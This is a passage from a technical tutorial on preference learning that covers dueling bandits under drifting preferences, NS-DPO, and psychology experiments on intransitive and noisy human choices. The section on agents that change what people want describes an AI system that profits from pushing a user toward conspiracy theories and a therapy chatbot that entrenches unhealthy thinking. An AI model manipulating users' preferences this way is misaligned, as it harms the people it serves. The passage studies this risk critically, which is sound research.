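Some such trade-off is hard to avoid. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a deterministic voting rule has at least three possible winners and allows any ranking, either some voter can sometimes gain by lying or one voter always decides the result. Restricting the preferences people can have can avoid this. For example, if the options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, choosing the median favourite gives nobody a reason to lie.

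The courier's three Pareto optimal policies fit this description, with careful at one end, balanced in the middle and fast at the other. Since 60% of the raters like fast best, the median favourite is fast. When raters answer honestly, the average score is therefore 0.36 points lower than with balanced, and the smaller group bears the whole loss.

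## Tracking preferences that change over time

An agent with low regret must eventually stop experimenting (section 1), which is a problem if the person's goal can change. Suppose the courier's customer has speed and safety weights of (0.8, 0.2) for 5,000 rounds, then sees an accident and switches to (0.2, 0.8). By then the agent runs the fast policy twice in every round. Two fast runs have equal scores, so each label is a coin toss before and after the switch. The agent therefore can't detect the change from the labels, and it loses 4.8 points in every remaining round.

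The agent has to keep testing other policies to notice a change in preferences, and it has to discount old labels to adapt. Both reduce performance even when preferences stay the same. The customers in section 4 announced their new weights, but here the agent has to infer them from one-bit labels.

### A benchmark that moves

Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best choice in each round, while ordinary, or static, regret compares it with the best single choice for all rounds. In the example, the best single policy is balanced, which scores 7 throughout. The best policy in each round is fast at first and careful later, and it scores 8.4. An agent that always runs balanced therefore has zero static regret, but its dynamic regret after 10,000 rounds is 14,000.

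Most of the theory concerns dueling bandits. It measures regret in win probabilities, as in section 2, but against the best arm of each round. Each round adds at most 1/2 to the regret, so the total over 10,000 rounds is at most 5,000.

If preferences can change without limit, no agent can do well. Suppose there are two arms, and a coin toss before each round decides which one always wins. Any agent then loses 1/4 per round on average. Theorems therefore limit the amount of change. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, use two measures:

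- The number of switches, S, counts how often the win probabilities change. The bounds below count the initial preferences as one switch, so S = 1 means that nothing changes.
- The total variation, V, adds up the largest change in any win probability from each round to the next.

The table uses the courier's four policies to compare a sudden change of weights with a steady drift from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8) over 10,000 rounds. The last two columns show the growth rates that Saha and Gupta prove, ignoring constants and logarithms.

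| Change | S | V | √(SKT) | K^(1/3) · V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sudden switch | 2 | 0.98 | 283 | 733 |
| Even drift | 10,000 | 1.4 | 20,000 | 818 |

The bound in S is better for the sudden switch. It is useless for the drift because it exceeds 5,000, the most that any agent can lose.

### How much to forget

The bound in V comes from a trade-off that affects any agent that forgets. Suppose the agent uses only the labels from the last W rounds. With K arms, each arm appears in about W/K of them, so the error from noisy labels is about √(K/W). If the win probabilities drift by V/T per round, the oldest labels in the window are out of date by up to W·V/T. The loss per round is then about

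√(K/W) + W·V/T

The two terms are equal when W = K^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3). Each is then (KV/T)^(1/3), and multiplying by T rounds gives K^(1/3) · V^(1/3) · T^(2/3). For 10 arms, 10,000 rounds and V = 10, the best window is about 215 rounds:

| Window W | Error from noise | Error from drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 215 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

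Real drift may come in bursts, so the proof divides the T rounds into blocks of length W. Within a block, the best fixed arm falls short of choosing the best arm in every round by at most about W times the variation in that block. Summed over all blocks, this shortfall is at most about WV. Learning afresh adds regret of about √(KW) in each of the T/W blocks. The total regret is about T√(K/W) + WV, which is the same trade-off.

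Saha and Gupta's algorithm gradually reduces the influence of old comparisons instead of using a window. It runs two copies of EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm for rewards that an adversary may change. Each copy chooses one of the two arms to compare and receives a reward when its arm wins. In every round, each copy gives every arm a small share of the total weight, so an arm that has lost for a long time can recover quickly after a switch. Because each copy learns about K arms rather than all K² pairs, the first bound grows only with √K. The theorem does not assume that the arms have hidden scores or a consistent order.

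Ignoring constants and logarithms, with K = 10 arms and T = 10,000 rounds, the bound is 1,000 for S = 10 and about 2,150 for V = 10. Regret can't exceed T/2 = 5,000, so the bounds stop being informative when they reach that value, at S = 250 and V = 125. Both bounds reach T when S or V reaches T/K = 1,000.

The theorem also multiplies both bounds by log(KT/δ), which is 14.5 for δ = 0.05. Even if the unstated constant were 1, the bound for S = 10 would be 14,500, and it would fall below the maximum possible regret only after about 115,000 rounds.

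Saha and Gupta also prove lower bounds of the same order in S, V, K and T. They divide time into S stretches and in each one secretly make a random arm slightly better than the rest. The agent has to find the new best arm in every stretch, which adds regret of about √(KT/S) each time, or √(SKT) in total. No algorithm can therefore improve the rate for all problems with a given S or V, however it forgets old data.

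### When nobody knows how much will change

The agent above needs to know S or V in advance. If S is unknown, Saha and Gupta's bound rises from √(SKT) to S√(KT), or from 1,000 to about 3,160 in the example. Choosing the best window also requires knowing V. A window of 215 rounds suits V = 10, but if V is 0.1, the best window is about 4,600 rounds and the shorter one has nearly five times the noise.

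An alternative is to detect changes and restart after each one. In *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022), the agent keeps a window of recent labels for every pair of arms, and discards what it has learned if an arm wins much more often in one half of the window than in the other. This suits a sudden change, such as a second person starting to use a shared account, better than a slow drift. The agent must keep comparing all K(K−1)/2 pairs to fill the windows, so the main term of the regret bound grows with K instead of √K. For M stationary stretches over T rounds, that term is about K√(MT·log(T/(MK))). With 10 arms, 10 stretches and 10,000 rounds, it is nearly 6,800, which is more than the maximum possible regret.

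S and V also count preference changes that don't affect which arm is best. Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, give an example with three arms. The first arm has a fixed 55% chance of beating each of the others, while the other two take turns beating each other with certainty. S and V are both approximately T, yet an agent that always plays the first arm has zero regret.

One algorithm adapts to the number of times the Condorcet winner changes, without knowing that number. A Condorcet winner is an arm that beats every other arm more than half the time. The agent plays random pairs from a set of good arms and removes an arm once another has beaten it by a clear margin over some period. At random times it retries the removed arms, since one of them may have become the best. If no good arms remain, it starts again.

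If the winner changes C times, the regret bound is a constant times log³(T) · K√((C + 1)T). With 10 arms, 10,000 rounds and C = 10, K√((C + 1)T) is about 3,300 and log³(T) is about 781. If the constant were 1, the bound would become informative only after more than two trillion rounds. The result is valuable because it shows that an agent can adapt at this rate, but designers can't use it to estimate regret in practice.

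### Ignoring changes that do little harm

Even a change of winner may not matter, because if two nearly equal policies keep alternating as the winner, an agent can stay with either. Kleine Buening and Saha therefore define a significant shift, which occurs only when no arm has remained safe since the last such shift. An arm stops being safe when its regret over some period reaches √K times the square root of the period's length.

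Whether an agent can track only significant shifts depends on the structure of the preferences. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, prove that having a Condorcet winner in every round isn't enough. They construct problems with three arms and no significant shifts in which any algorithm's regret can be at least T/8 over T rounds.

In one construction, a coin toss before each round decides between two sets of preferences. A always beats C in one set and always loses to C in the other. B is almost tied with both throughout, so it is a safe choice whose regret stays tiny. But averaged over the coin tosses, every pair splits 50–50, so the labels look the same whichever arm is safe and the agent can't find it.

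Two conditions together rule out such cases. Suppose arm A ranks above arm B, and B above arm C. An arm's margin over another is its chance of beating it minus one half.

- Strong stochastic transitivity means that A's margin over C is at least as large as both A's margin over B and B's margin over C.
- The stochastic triangle inequality means that A's margin over C is at most the sum of the other two margins.

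The construction above violates the triangle inequality, since two tiny margins cannot add up to 1/2. A similar construction violates only transitivity. When transitivity and the triangle inequality both hold in every round, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm achieves regret of order √(K(L + 1)T), up to a factor of log³(T), without knowing the number L of significant shifts. In the running example with L = 10, this is about 1,050 without the logarithmic factor. ANACONDA also adapts to significant shifts under these conditions, but its bound is larger by a factor of √K.

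The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions, even if every arm's score changes in every round. Kleine Buening and Saha say that models with any symmetric, increasing link function do too, but the triangle inequality can fail if the link gets steeper away from zero.

Pooling labels from people with different goals can also break the conditions. For the two groups in section 7, fast beats balanced 55% of the time and balanced beats careful 63% of the time, so strong transitivity requires fast to beat careful at least 63% of the time, but it does so only 60% of the time. The guarantee for significant shifts therefore doesn't apply to the pooled labels, even though each rater satisfies both conditions.

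### Learning from dated labels

Developers of language models often train on comparisons that people made over months or years. The agent can't run new tests, but it can use the dates of the comparisons. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) adapts DPO (section 7) to this case with a method called NS-DPO, for "non-stationary". The method assumes a Bradley-Terry model whose scores can change over time, so each label depends on the scores when the person gave it.

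The goal is a model that suits the current scores. NS-DPO fits one set of scores to all the labels, but multiplies the loss for each label by γ^k, where k is the number of time steps between that label and the most recent ones. With γ = 0.95, a label from 14 steps earlier has about half the weight of the most recent labels, and one from 50 steps earlier has about 8%. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO.

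For scores linear in d features and n labels, the theorem sets γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)) and bounds the shortfall in reward by about

d · √B / n^(1/4)

up to constants and logarithms. B limits the total distance that the weights move over the T time steps. The benchmark is the best KL-penalised policy for the present, so the bound doesn't cover losses at earlier times. With 10 features and B = 1, an allowed error of 0.1 requires about 100 million labels. Without drift, the usual rate is 1/√n.

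The theorem also needs conditions that are difficult to check:

- The developer must know B before training.
- Every time step must have about the same number of labels, because the theorem assumes nothing about how the weights move.
- The reference model's responses must cover all directions in the feature space (see section 3).

The bound also gets weaker as kappa grows (section 2).

Collecting labels for longer may not help if preferences keep drifting at a constant rate. B then grows in proportion to T, so the formula gives the same γ however long the history is. The agent effectively learns from a fixed number of recent labels, and the detailed bound in the theorem stops shrinking.

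Son and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 8 features and 20 labels at each of 100 time steps. The true weights stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated gradually over the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of the final preferences correctly for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97. The theorem's formula gives γ = 0.94 for these weights, which moved a total distance of about 3.1. A sliding window of 33 steps eventually did about as well, but longer windows included labels from before the change and did worse.

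They then fine-tuned a language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on three kinds of simulated drift:

- Labels based on opinion surveys moved gradually from American answers to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Accuracy on the final preferences was above 60% with NS-DPO and around 55% with methods that ignored the dates. Adding the date to each prompt made no meaningful difference.
- One reward model supplied the labels up to a change point, and another supplied them afterwards. NS-DPO's advantage reached as much as 20 percentage points when the models disagreed on most pairs and the change came late.
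- Labels moved gradually from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. NS-DPO was over 10 points more accurate than DPO.

The method matched DPO both when there was no drift and when no more than 70% of the labels had changed. These results show that down-weighting works if preferences reverse on a large scale. The tests don't show how much people's preferences really drift, because Son and colleagues simulated all of the changes. They also kept only survey answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. *PEARL* (2026), which studies drift that affects only some users, also simulates it. One of its tests gradually reverses the rewards of 75% of users.

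A developer can measure drift by asking people to compare the same pairs at regular intervals. If 80 of 100 people prefer A to B in January and 60 of 100 do in June, the difference is about three standard errors. But a change in who is answering could also produce this difference, so the developer should ask the same people each time or at least record who they are.

### Why the bandit proofs do not cover trajectories

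No published result appears to bound the dynamic regret of an agent that learns from comparisons of whole trajectories while the person's goal drifts. The results for multiple objectives in sections 5 and 6 assume a fixed goal. Treating every policy as an arm would make Saha and Gupta's bound meaningless because there are far too many policies (section 4).

The proofs in section 2 avoid this problem by estimating d weights instead of comparing policies directly, but this changes the trade-off involved in forgetting old labels. Averaging the labels on one pair of arms gives an expected result between the lowest and highest win probabilities in the window, whereas fitting weights to labels on different pairs can give weights outside the range of those the person held at any time.

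Suppose a customer always cares equally about speed and safety but gradually becomes more decisive, so both weights rise from 0.4 to 0.8. If the agent tested speed early and safety late, it fits weights of about (0.4, 0.8). Under these weights, careful scores 8.8 and balanced scores 8.4, so the agent switches to careful, even though balanced was better throughout.

Some methods can control this error when rewards are numerical. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) treats the drift within each block as model error and uses algorithms that tolerate such error. Its regret bound has the best possible exponents of T and the total drift.

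The environment can also change over time. For an agent that sees numerical rewards, *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) derives a window trade-off with extra terms for changes in the transition probabilities. Balancing those terms gives regret of order T^(3/4) instead of T^(2/3). For 10,000 steps, that is 1,000 instead of 464, ignoring all other factors.

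The algorithms that adapt to an unknown amount of change also need a Condorcet winner, which may not exist when policies have random outcomes, even if a single score explains every label. Suppose each policy produces one of three scores with equal probability: 20, 40 or 90 for policy A, 10, 60 or 80 for B, and 30, 50 or 70 for C. The gaps are large enough that the run with the higher score almost always wins. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 56% of the time, although all three average 50.

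Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, avoid counting arms by letting the agent choose from a continuous range, such as the weights in a mixture of rewards. In each round, the agent tries two settings on opposite sides of its current one, in a random direction. The label indicates which side is better, and averaging over random directions gives an approximate gradient that a standard optimiser can follow. If the loss is convex in every round, dynamic regret is of order

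T^(3/4) · √(1 + P/D)

where P is the total distance that the benchmark moves and D is the width of the range. The agent doesn't need to know P. For 10,000 rounds and P/D = 10, this is about 3,300, ignoring constants. Because the two settings are close together, their losses are too, and the agent mainly needs to know the link function's slope at zero.

The gradient step fails for trajectories because two almost identical policies can produce very different trajectories. The link function then acts on large score differences between individual trajectories, so the average label no longer measures the small difference between the policies' average scores. A linear link would remove this particular problem.

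### When the agent changes what people want

The bounds above assume that the agent's actions don't affect how preferences change. Lu and colleagues make this assumption explicit by fixing all the losses before the agent starts. But a recommender system or a chatbot may itself change what its users want.

This gives the courier an incentive to make customers' preferences more extreme. A customer with equal weights can get a score of at most 7, while one who cares only about speed can get 10. An agent that maximises satisfaction at each moment would gain 3 points per trip by persuading the first customer that safety doesn't matter. Comparisons can't establish that the customer who cares only about speed is better off, because they don't put scores from different times on a common scale.

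Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a decision process in which actions affect both the environment and the person's reward function. In their main example, an AI system can make Bob believe conspiracy theories by showing them to him. Bob rates this influence at −100 before he believes the theories and at +100 afterward. Influencing him at each of 20 steps therefore earns a total of −100 + 19 × 100 = 1,800.

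Dynamic regret can't settle whether this is good behaviour, because the benchmark depends on what the agent has already done. Suppose doing nothing is worth zero to Bob in his original state. There are two ways to define the benchmark:

- Take Bob's preferences as they actually developed and ask for the best action at each step. The system that influences him then has a regret of 100 for the first step and zero afterwards, so its average regret vanishes.
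- Compare the system with the policy that would have earned the most in total, including through its effect on Bob. That policy manipulates him, so a system that leaves him alone has a regret of 1,800 after 20 steps.

The first definition does not penalize an agent for manipulating the person's preferences, and the second rewards the agent for doing so. A guarantee of low dynamic regret is therefore no evidence that the agent respected what the person originally wanted.

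An alternative is to judge every step by the person's initial preferences. If Bob starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, the best policy is then to leave him alone, but if he already believes them, the best policy is to keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's initial preferences and then encourages his unhealthy thought patterns, even though he would have come to question them.

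Judging an agent by the person's final preferences has the opposite problem. An assistant asked to help someone eat healthily can succeed by this measure if it soothes their worries until they are happy with fast food. Shortening the agent's planning horizon removes some incentives to influence people but can create others.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. They find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that the agent should do nothing in many settings. Adding the person's state of mind to the agent's model doesn't help, since someone still has to decide which state of mind to use when judging the outcome. That choice can't be made from the mathematics alone, because the same reward numbers can describe harmful manipulation or influence that seems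 desirable, depending on the situation they represent.

Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help others acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. A developer can at least measure an agent's influence on preferences by randomly assigning some users to a fixed policy and comparing how the two groups' preferences change. The comparison would show whether the agent changes what people want, but not whether the change makes them better off.

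## Checking the assumptions against how people choose

The theorems in earlier sections assume that a person's labels reflect one stable score plus noise. Psychologists have tested this assumption for more than fifty years, mostly by asking people to choose between gambles. Evidence from people who label text is newer and more limited, and much of it consists of ratings or agreement rates, which test the assumption only indirectly. An experiment with a simulated delivery van tests it more directly for trajectories.

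### Cycles in one person's choices

If a fixed score explains a person's labels, and they choose A over B and B over C more than half the time, they must also choose A over C more than half the time. Psychologists call this weak stochastic transitivity. To test it, an experimenter has to show the same person all three pairs many times.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce violations. His five gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00 (gamble e). Each step from one gamble to the next added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were easy to overlook. From 18 Harvard students, Tversky kept the 8 whose early choices suggested a cycle. They then chose between every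 pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. One participant's choices were:

| Pair | Chose the first gamble |
|---|---|
| a and b | 75% |
| b and c | 85% |
| c and d | 80% |
| d and e | 85% |
| a and e | 15% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first four rows imply that this person would choose a over e 99.7% of the time. Six of the eight participants had cycles in their majority choices, always in the direction Tversky predicted. When Tversky explained transitivity to them afterwards, they were almost certain their own preferences satisfied it.

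Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute this conclusion. They note that Tversky used an incorrect statistical test, and that a 1985 reanalysis found only one significant violation. They mainly object that majority choices average over a person's changing circumstances. In their example, a professor always picks the nearest of three meeting places, but she teaches in a different building each day. She picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, although her ranking is consistent at every moment.

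If a person's ranking can vary but is always transitive, then for any three options

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The professor's total is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the maximum allowed. The participant in the table chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% of the time, and a over e 15% of the time, for a total of 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. With only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily produce an excess of that size. Regenwetter and colleagues found one clear violation among Tversky's eight participants and one borderline case.

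They also repeated the experiment with 18 people who were not preselected, and added two new sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, two violated the inequality significantly, about as many as chance alone would produce. Both came from the same person. In simulations, the test detected 77% of a wide range of possible violations.

*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) is less reassuring, summarising Bayesian analyses of four replications that found strong evidence against the inequality for about a quarter of participants, although one replication had preselected its participants, as Tversky did. In the paper's reanalysis of Tversky's data, the choices of two of the eight participants were fit well only by a model with cycles. For four others, models with and without cycles both fit, so even 20 choices per pair can be too few to tell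 whether a person's preferences are cyclic.

This dispute matters less for the theorems than it might seem, because the professor has no fixed score either, and the Bradley-Terry model rules out her choices just as it does a true cycle. If the ranking depends on the situation, a developer can record the situation and add it to the features, but no score can fit a cycle that persists when the situation stays the same.

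Research on language models often takes cyclic preferences for granted. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Tversky among others for the claim that people's preferences cycle, and adds a cyclic component to a reward model. This raised a small model's score on a standard benchmark by 1.23% over the baselines. But this gain doesn't show that any one person's preferences cycle, because a more flexible model can fit better for many reasons, and pooled labels can cycle even if no individual's do (section 7). Showing that a single rater's judgments of text cycle would require a design like Tversky's.

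*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measures cycles in language models' judgments of long answers. The models' cycle rates ranged from 4.7% to 15.3%, while a judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples. These rates aren't evidence about how people choose, but they matter to developers who replace human labels with a model's.

### Thresholds instead of weighted sums

Tversky explained the cycles with a rule in which people ignore small differences. Suppose a courier customer picks the safer run if the safety gap exceeds 5 points, and the faster run otherwise. They choose fast (10, 2) over balanced (7, 7), because the safety gap is exactly 5, and balanced over careful (2, 10), because the gap is 3. But they choose careful over fast, because the gap is 8. One of Tversky's participants described almost this rule. He took the higher prize when two gambles were close, and the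 better chance of winning when they were far apart.

Whether such a rule affects the labels depends on which options are compared. Tversky showed three sets of gambles to 36 other students, and 13 of them met his criterion for a likely cycle on the original set. Six met it on a set with the differences in the chance of winning doubled, and eight on a set with smaller differences between prizes.

This complicates the point in section 2 that comparing runs of similar quality makes labels more informative. If the developer shows this customer only pairs with a safety gap of 5 or less, the labels depend on speed alone. A linear model with a safety weight of zero then predicts every label correctly, including held-out labels on similar pairs. The agent therefore runs fast, although the customer would choose careful.

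Ranyard and colleagues compared the threshold rule with one in which people always weigh the difference in chance against the difference in prize. For about a fifth of participants, the second rule fit better and implied violations of transitivity. When either rule produces a cycle, adding features to a linear model can't help, because no model that scores each gamble separately can reproduce the choices.

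Some other departures from linear utility are easier to repair. If each extra point of speed matters less than the one before, a developer can make the score linear again by using the square root of speed as a feature. It is harder to model a customer who refuses to trade safety for speed. Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain in speed always makes up for running a red light, so the model would need an unbounded penalty to represent a customer who rejects every run with a red-light violation, however fast. A developer can look for such refusals by increasing the speed gain in steps and checking whether the customer's choice ever changes. Tversky's gambles don't test for either problem.

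### Judging decisions instead of summed rewards

Many theorems about trajectories also assume that the score is a sum of rewards over the steps. Ren and Xie's result in section 3, for example, depends on this. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare that assumption with an alternative, in which people judge how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones available. They call this quantity "regret", but it belongs to a single clip of behaviour and has nothing to do with an agent's regret while learning. To keep the two apart, call it decision loss. When actions have predictable effects, it is

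decision loss = best return possible from the start of the clip − (reward collected in the clip + best return possible from its end)

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every step until it arrives. In one clip it drives three steps towards its destination, and in another it drives three steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −3, so under the summed-reward model a person picks each clip half the time. The first clip has a decision loss of 0, and the second has a decision loss of 6 because the van wasted three steps and needs three more to get back. With logistic noise, a person who chooses by decision loss picks the first clip 99.8% of the time.

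Knox and colleagues tested the two models on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and each other step subtracted 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants recruited online learned these values as dollar amounts and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate what each model predicted for every pair.

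They measured fit by the average loss per label (section 6), where lower is better, on data they had not used to set the model's scale. Random guessing scores 0.69, summed reward scored 0.62 and decision loss scored 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer the person gave. Decision loss fit better, but both models left most of the variation unexplained. In a separate test on pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's position improved more, with rank correlations of about 0.3.

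Knox and colleagues then learned rewards from the labels under each model and computed the best policy for them. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, although the decision-loss policies usually earned slightly more. With between 18 and 91 comparisons, the decision-loss model reached near-optimal performance more often. In this small task, then, the wrong model mainly increased the number of labels needed, but this result depended on a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected solely to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the summed-reward model did worse than choosing actions at random.

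One reason is that comparisons between clips of the same length can't reveal a constant added to the reward for every step, because the constant cancels. But in a task that ends when the van arrives, the constant can change which behavior is best. If the van loses 1 point per step, it should hurry, but adding 2 points to every step makes it better never to arrive. Knox and colleagues prove that decision loss doesn't have this problem, and that with unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips it identifies the best policies even if the labels contain no noise.

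The two models agree exactly when both runs start in the same state, continue to the end and involve no chance. So a developer who compares whole courier trips from the same depot might lose little by assuming summed reward. The choice of model matters more when people compare short clips, as the human teachers in LEMUR's test did (section 5).

The models also differ when outcomes depend on chance. If a reckless run meets no pedestrians, it may collect a high reward, but its decision loss is still high. The delivery task had no randomness, so it doesn't show how people judge reckless runs that turn out well. The participants had also learned which outcomes were good. Someone watching an unfamiliar robot may not know the best action, and their labels would then reflect mistaken beliefs as well as goals.

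If people do judge decisions, the linear theorems in sections 2 and 3 don't apply directly. The best possible return is a maximum over policies, so it isn't linear in the unknown weights, even when the reward for each step is.

### The influence of other options

Under the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options, the odds of a person choosing one option over another don't depend on the other options available. Adding "careful" to a menu of "fast" and "balanced" may take choices from both, but it shouldn't change the ratio of "fast" to "balanced" choices. A developer can test this by asking the same person to choose from the pair and from the larger menu, several times each.

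Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite older behavioural research in which irrelevant alternatives and the order of presentation influenced choices. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, tested whether people's choices between lotteries are transitive. The lotteries were based on a paradox like the one in section 8, where each of three policies with random outcomes usually beats one of the others. Cycles could be the most common pattern of choice, even after they allowed for explanations based on noisy but transitive preferences. People also chose inconsistently, in systematic ways, between larger and smaller sets of options.

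The two findings are related. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then whichever option they pick from all three is one they would reject in one of the pairs. We can't predict that pick from their pairwise choices alone.

These experiments used gambles, but the same problem could affect labels for language models. Developers who ask for a ranking of five answers and split it into ten pairs (section 3) assume that the rater would have ordered each pair the same way without seeing the other three answers. They can check this by showing the rater some of the answers again, one pair at a time.

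### What repeated labels show about noise

If someone chooses A with probability p each time, two independent answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A person who picks the better text 80% of the time gives the same answer twice 68% of the time. Low consistency does not by itself violate the Bradley-Terry model.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two replies from an assistant, and ten of them judged some of the pairs again after three days. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). When they had first called a reply only "slightly better", they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%), compared with 34 of the other 46 (74%). The model predicts a difference in this direction, since noise should matter more on close pairs. But the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, even if all 75 comparisons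 are treated as independent.

Because of this result, the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" labels. That makes sense for a test set, but discarding close calls from training data would lose valuable information. If the noise really is logistic, close calls are the most informative labels about the size of a score difference (section 2).

Agreement between raters varies considerably by task. In *RMB* (2024), student annotators agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. *HREF* (2024) used 16 annotators who had passed a qualification test, and their agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across categories of instruction. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that a human annotator matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time when "equal" was a possible answer. These differences could arise even if the noise followed the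 same curve in every task, because the texts may have been closer in quality in some tasks, or the raters may have wanted different things.

People also differ widely in how consistently they choose. In the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues, each person's choices among cash gambles modelled on Tversky's formed 200 triples. Some people had no cyclic triples, while one had 48, close to the 50 that coin tossing would produce. On average, 11% of triples were cyclic for these gambles, but only 3% for gambles with prizes such as coffees or film rentals. A single score fitted to everyone's labels could not account for these differences between people, but a separate score for each person could, because more consistent choices look the same as larger score differences.

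Ghafouri and colleagues provide stronger evidence that some errors are not just random noise around a score. They studied a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words, yet 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor's controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another. An agent trained on such labels may learn to respond to the wording.

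The errors also skewed toward lower harm ratings. Annotators with above-average inconsistency rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Collecting more labels would average out independent errors with a mean of zero, but not a shared bias. A ceiling effect may explain part of the association between inconsistency and lower ratings, though, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

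These were ratings of single prompts, not comparisons. If a rater is more lenient on some days, the leniency raises both scores when they compare two texts on the same day, so it cancels out. Sensitivity to wording may not cancel, because the two texts usually have different wording.

### When people have to answer

A forced choice between two options can't test completeness (section 6), because it produces an answer whether or not the person has a preference. Regenwetter and colleagues consider it unrealistic to rule out indifference or lack of preference when gambles involve complicated trade-offs. Forced choices can also make people's preferences look less transitive than they are. If someone has no preference between any two of three options and chooses at random in each pair, their three answers form a cycle a quarter of the time.

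Some studies let people answer without choosing one of the two options. HREF's annotators called 4.9% of pairs a tie. Participants in the delivery task could answer "same" or "can't tell", and Knox and colleagues left the "can't tell" answers out of their analysis. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, adding a "don't know" option to opinion surveys changes the answers dramatically. These results don't show how often people find two texts or trajectories incomparable because objectives conflict. Annotators may choose a tie in some of those cases, and people can answer "can't tell" for other reasons (section 6).

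A sharper test uses the small-improvement argument from section 6. Suppose a customer chooses the fast run over the careful one half the time, and the developer then speeds up the fast run until the customer prefers the new version to the old one 62% of the time. If both answers reflect a single score with logistic noise, the customer should also choose the improved run over the careful one 62% of the time. About 70 labels would distinguish this from 50% at two standard errors. If the share stays near 50%, the customer wasn't simply indifferent between the original runs.

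### Asking the same person again

Most of the theorems in sections 2 to 7 also assume that the person's score stays the same while the agent collects labels. To test this, a developer needs repeated labels at both short and long intervals. If preferences drifted, agreement would be lower after the longer interval. The 68% agreement after three days doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed, because agreement might have been just as low after an hour.

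Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated items in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of conversations with language models. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, reply and model were identical. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

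Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference to report, and attributed another 32% to preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one annotator rated the same answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer was neutral about whether a celebrity is a good role model, and it may have seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. They selected the 44 cases for large differences between ratings, so the percentages describe unstable ratings, not ratings in general.

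Other judgments are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again in reverse order after a substantial delay. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, whereas two random ratings would be that close only 52% of the time. But similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference.

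Pooled preferences can also be stable when individual labels are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected comparisons of where to place advertisements in a language model's replies. Across repeated random splits of the data, the preferences estimated from the two halves had a reliability of 0.97 to 0.98. This suggests that sampling error is small, because random inconsistencies largely cancel across many labels. It provides little evidence about drift, since both halves came from the same dataset, and a bias shared by every rater would appear in both halves.

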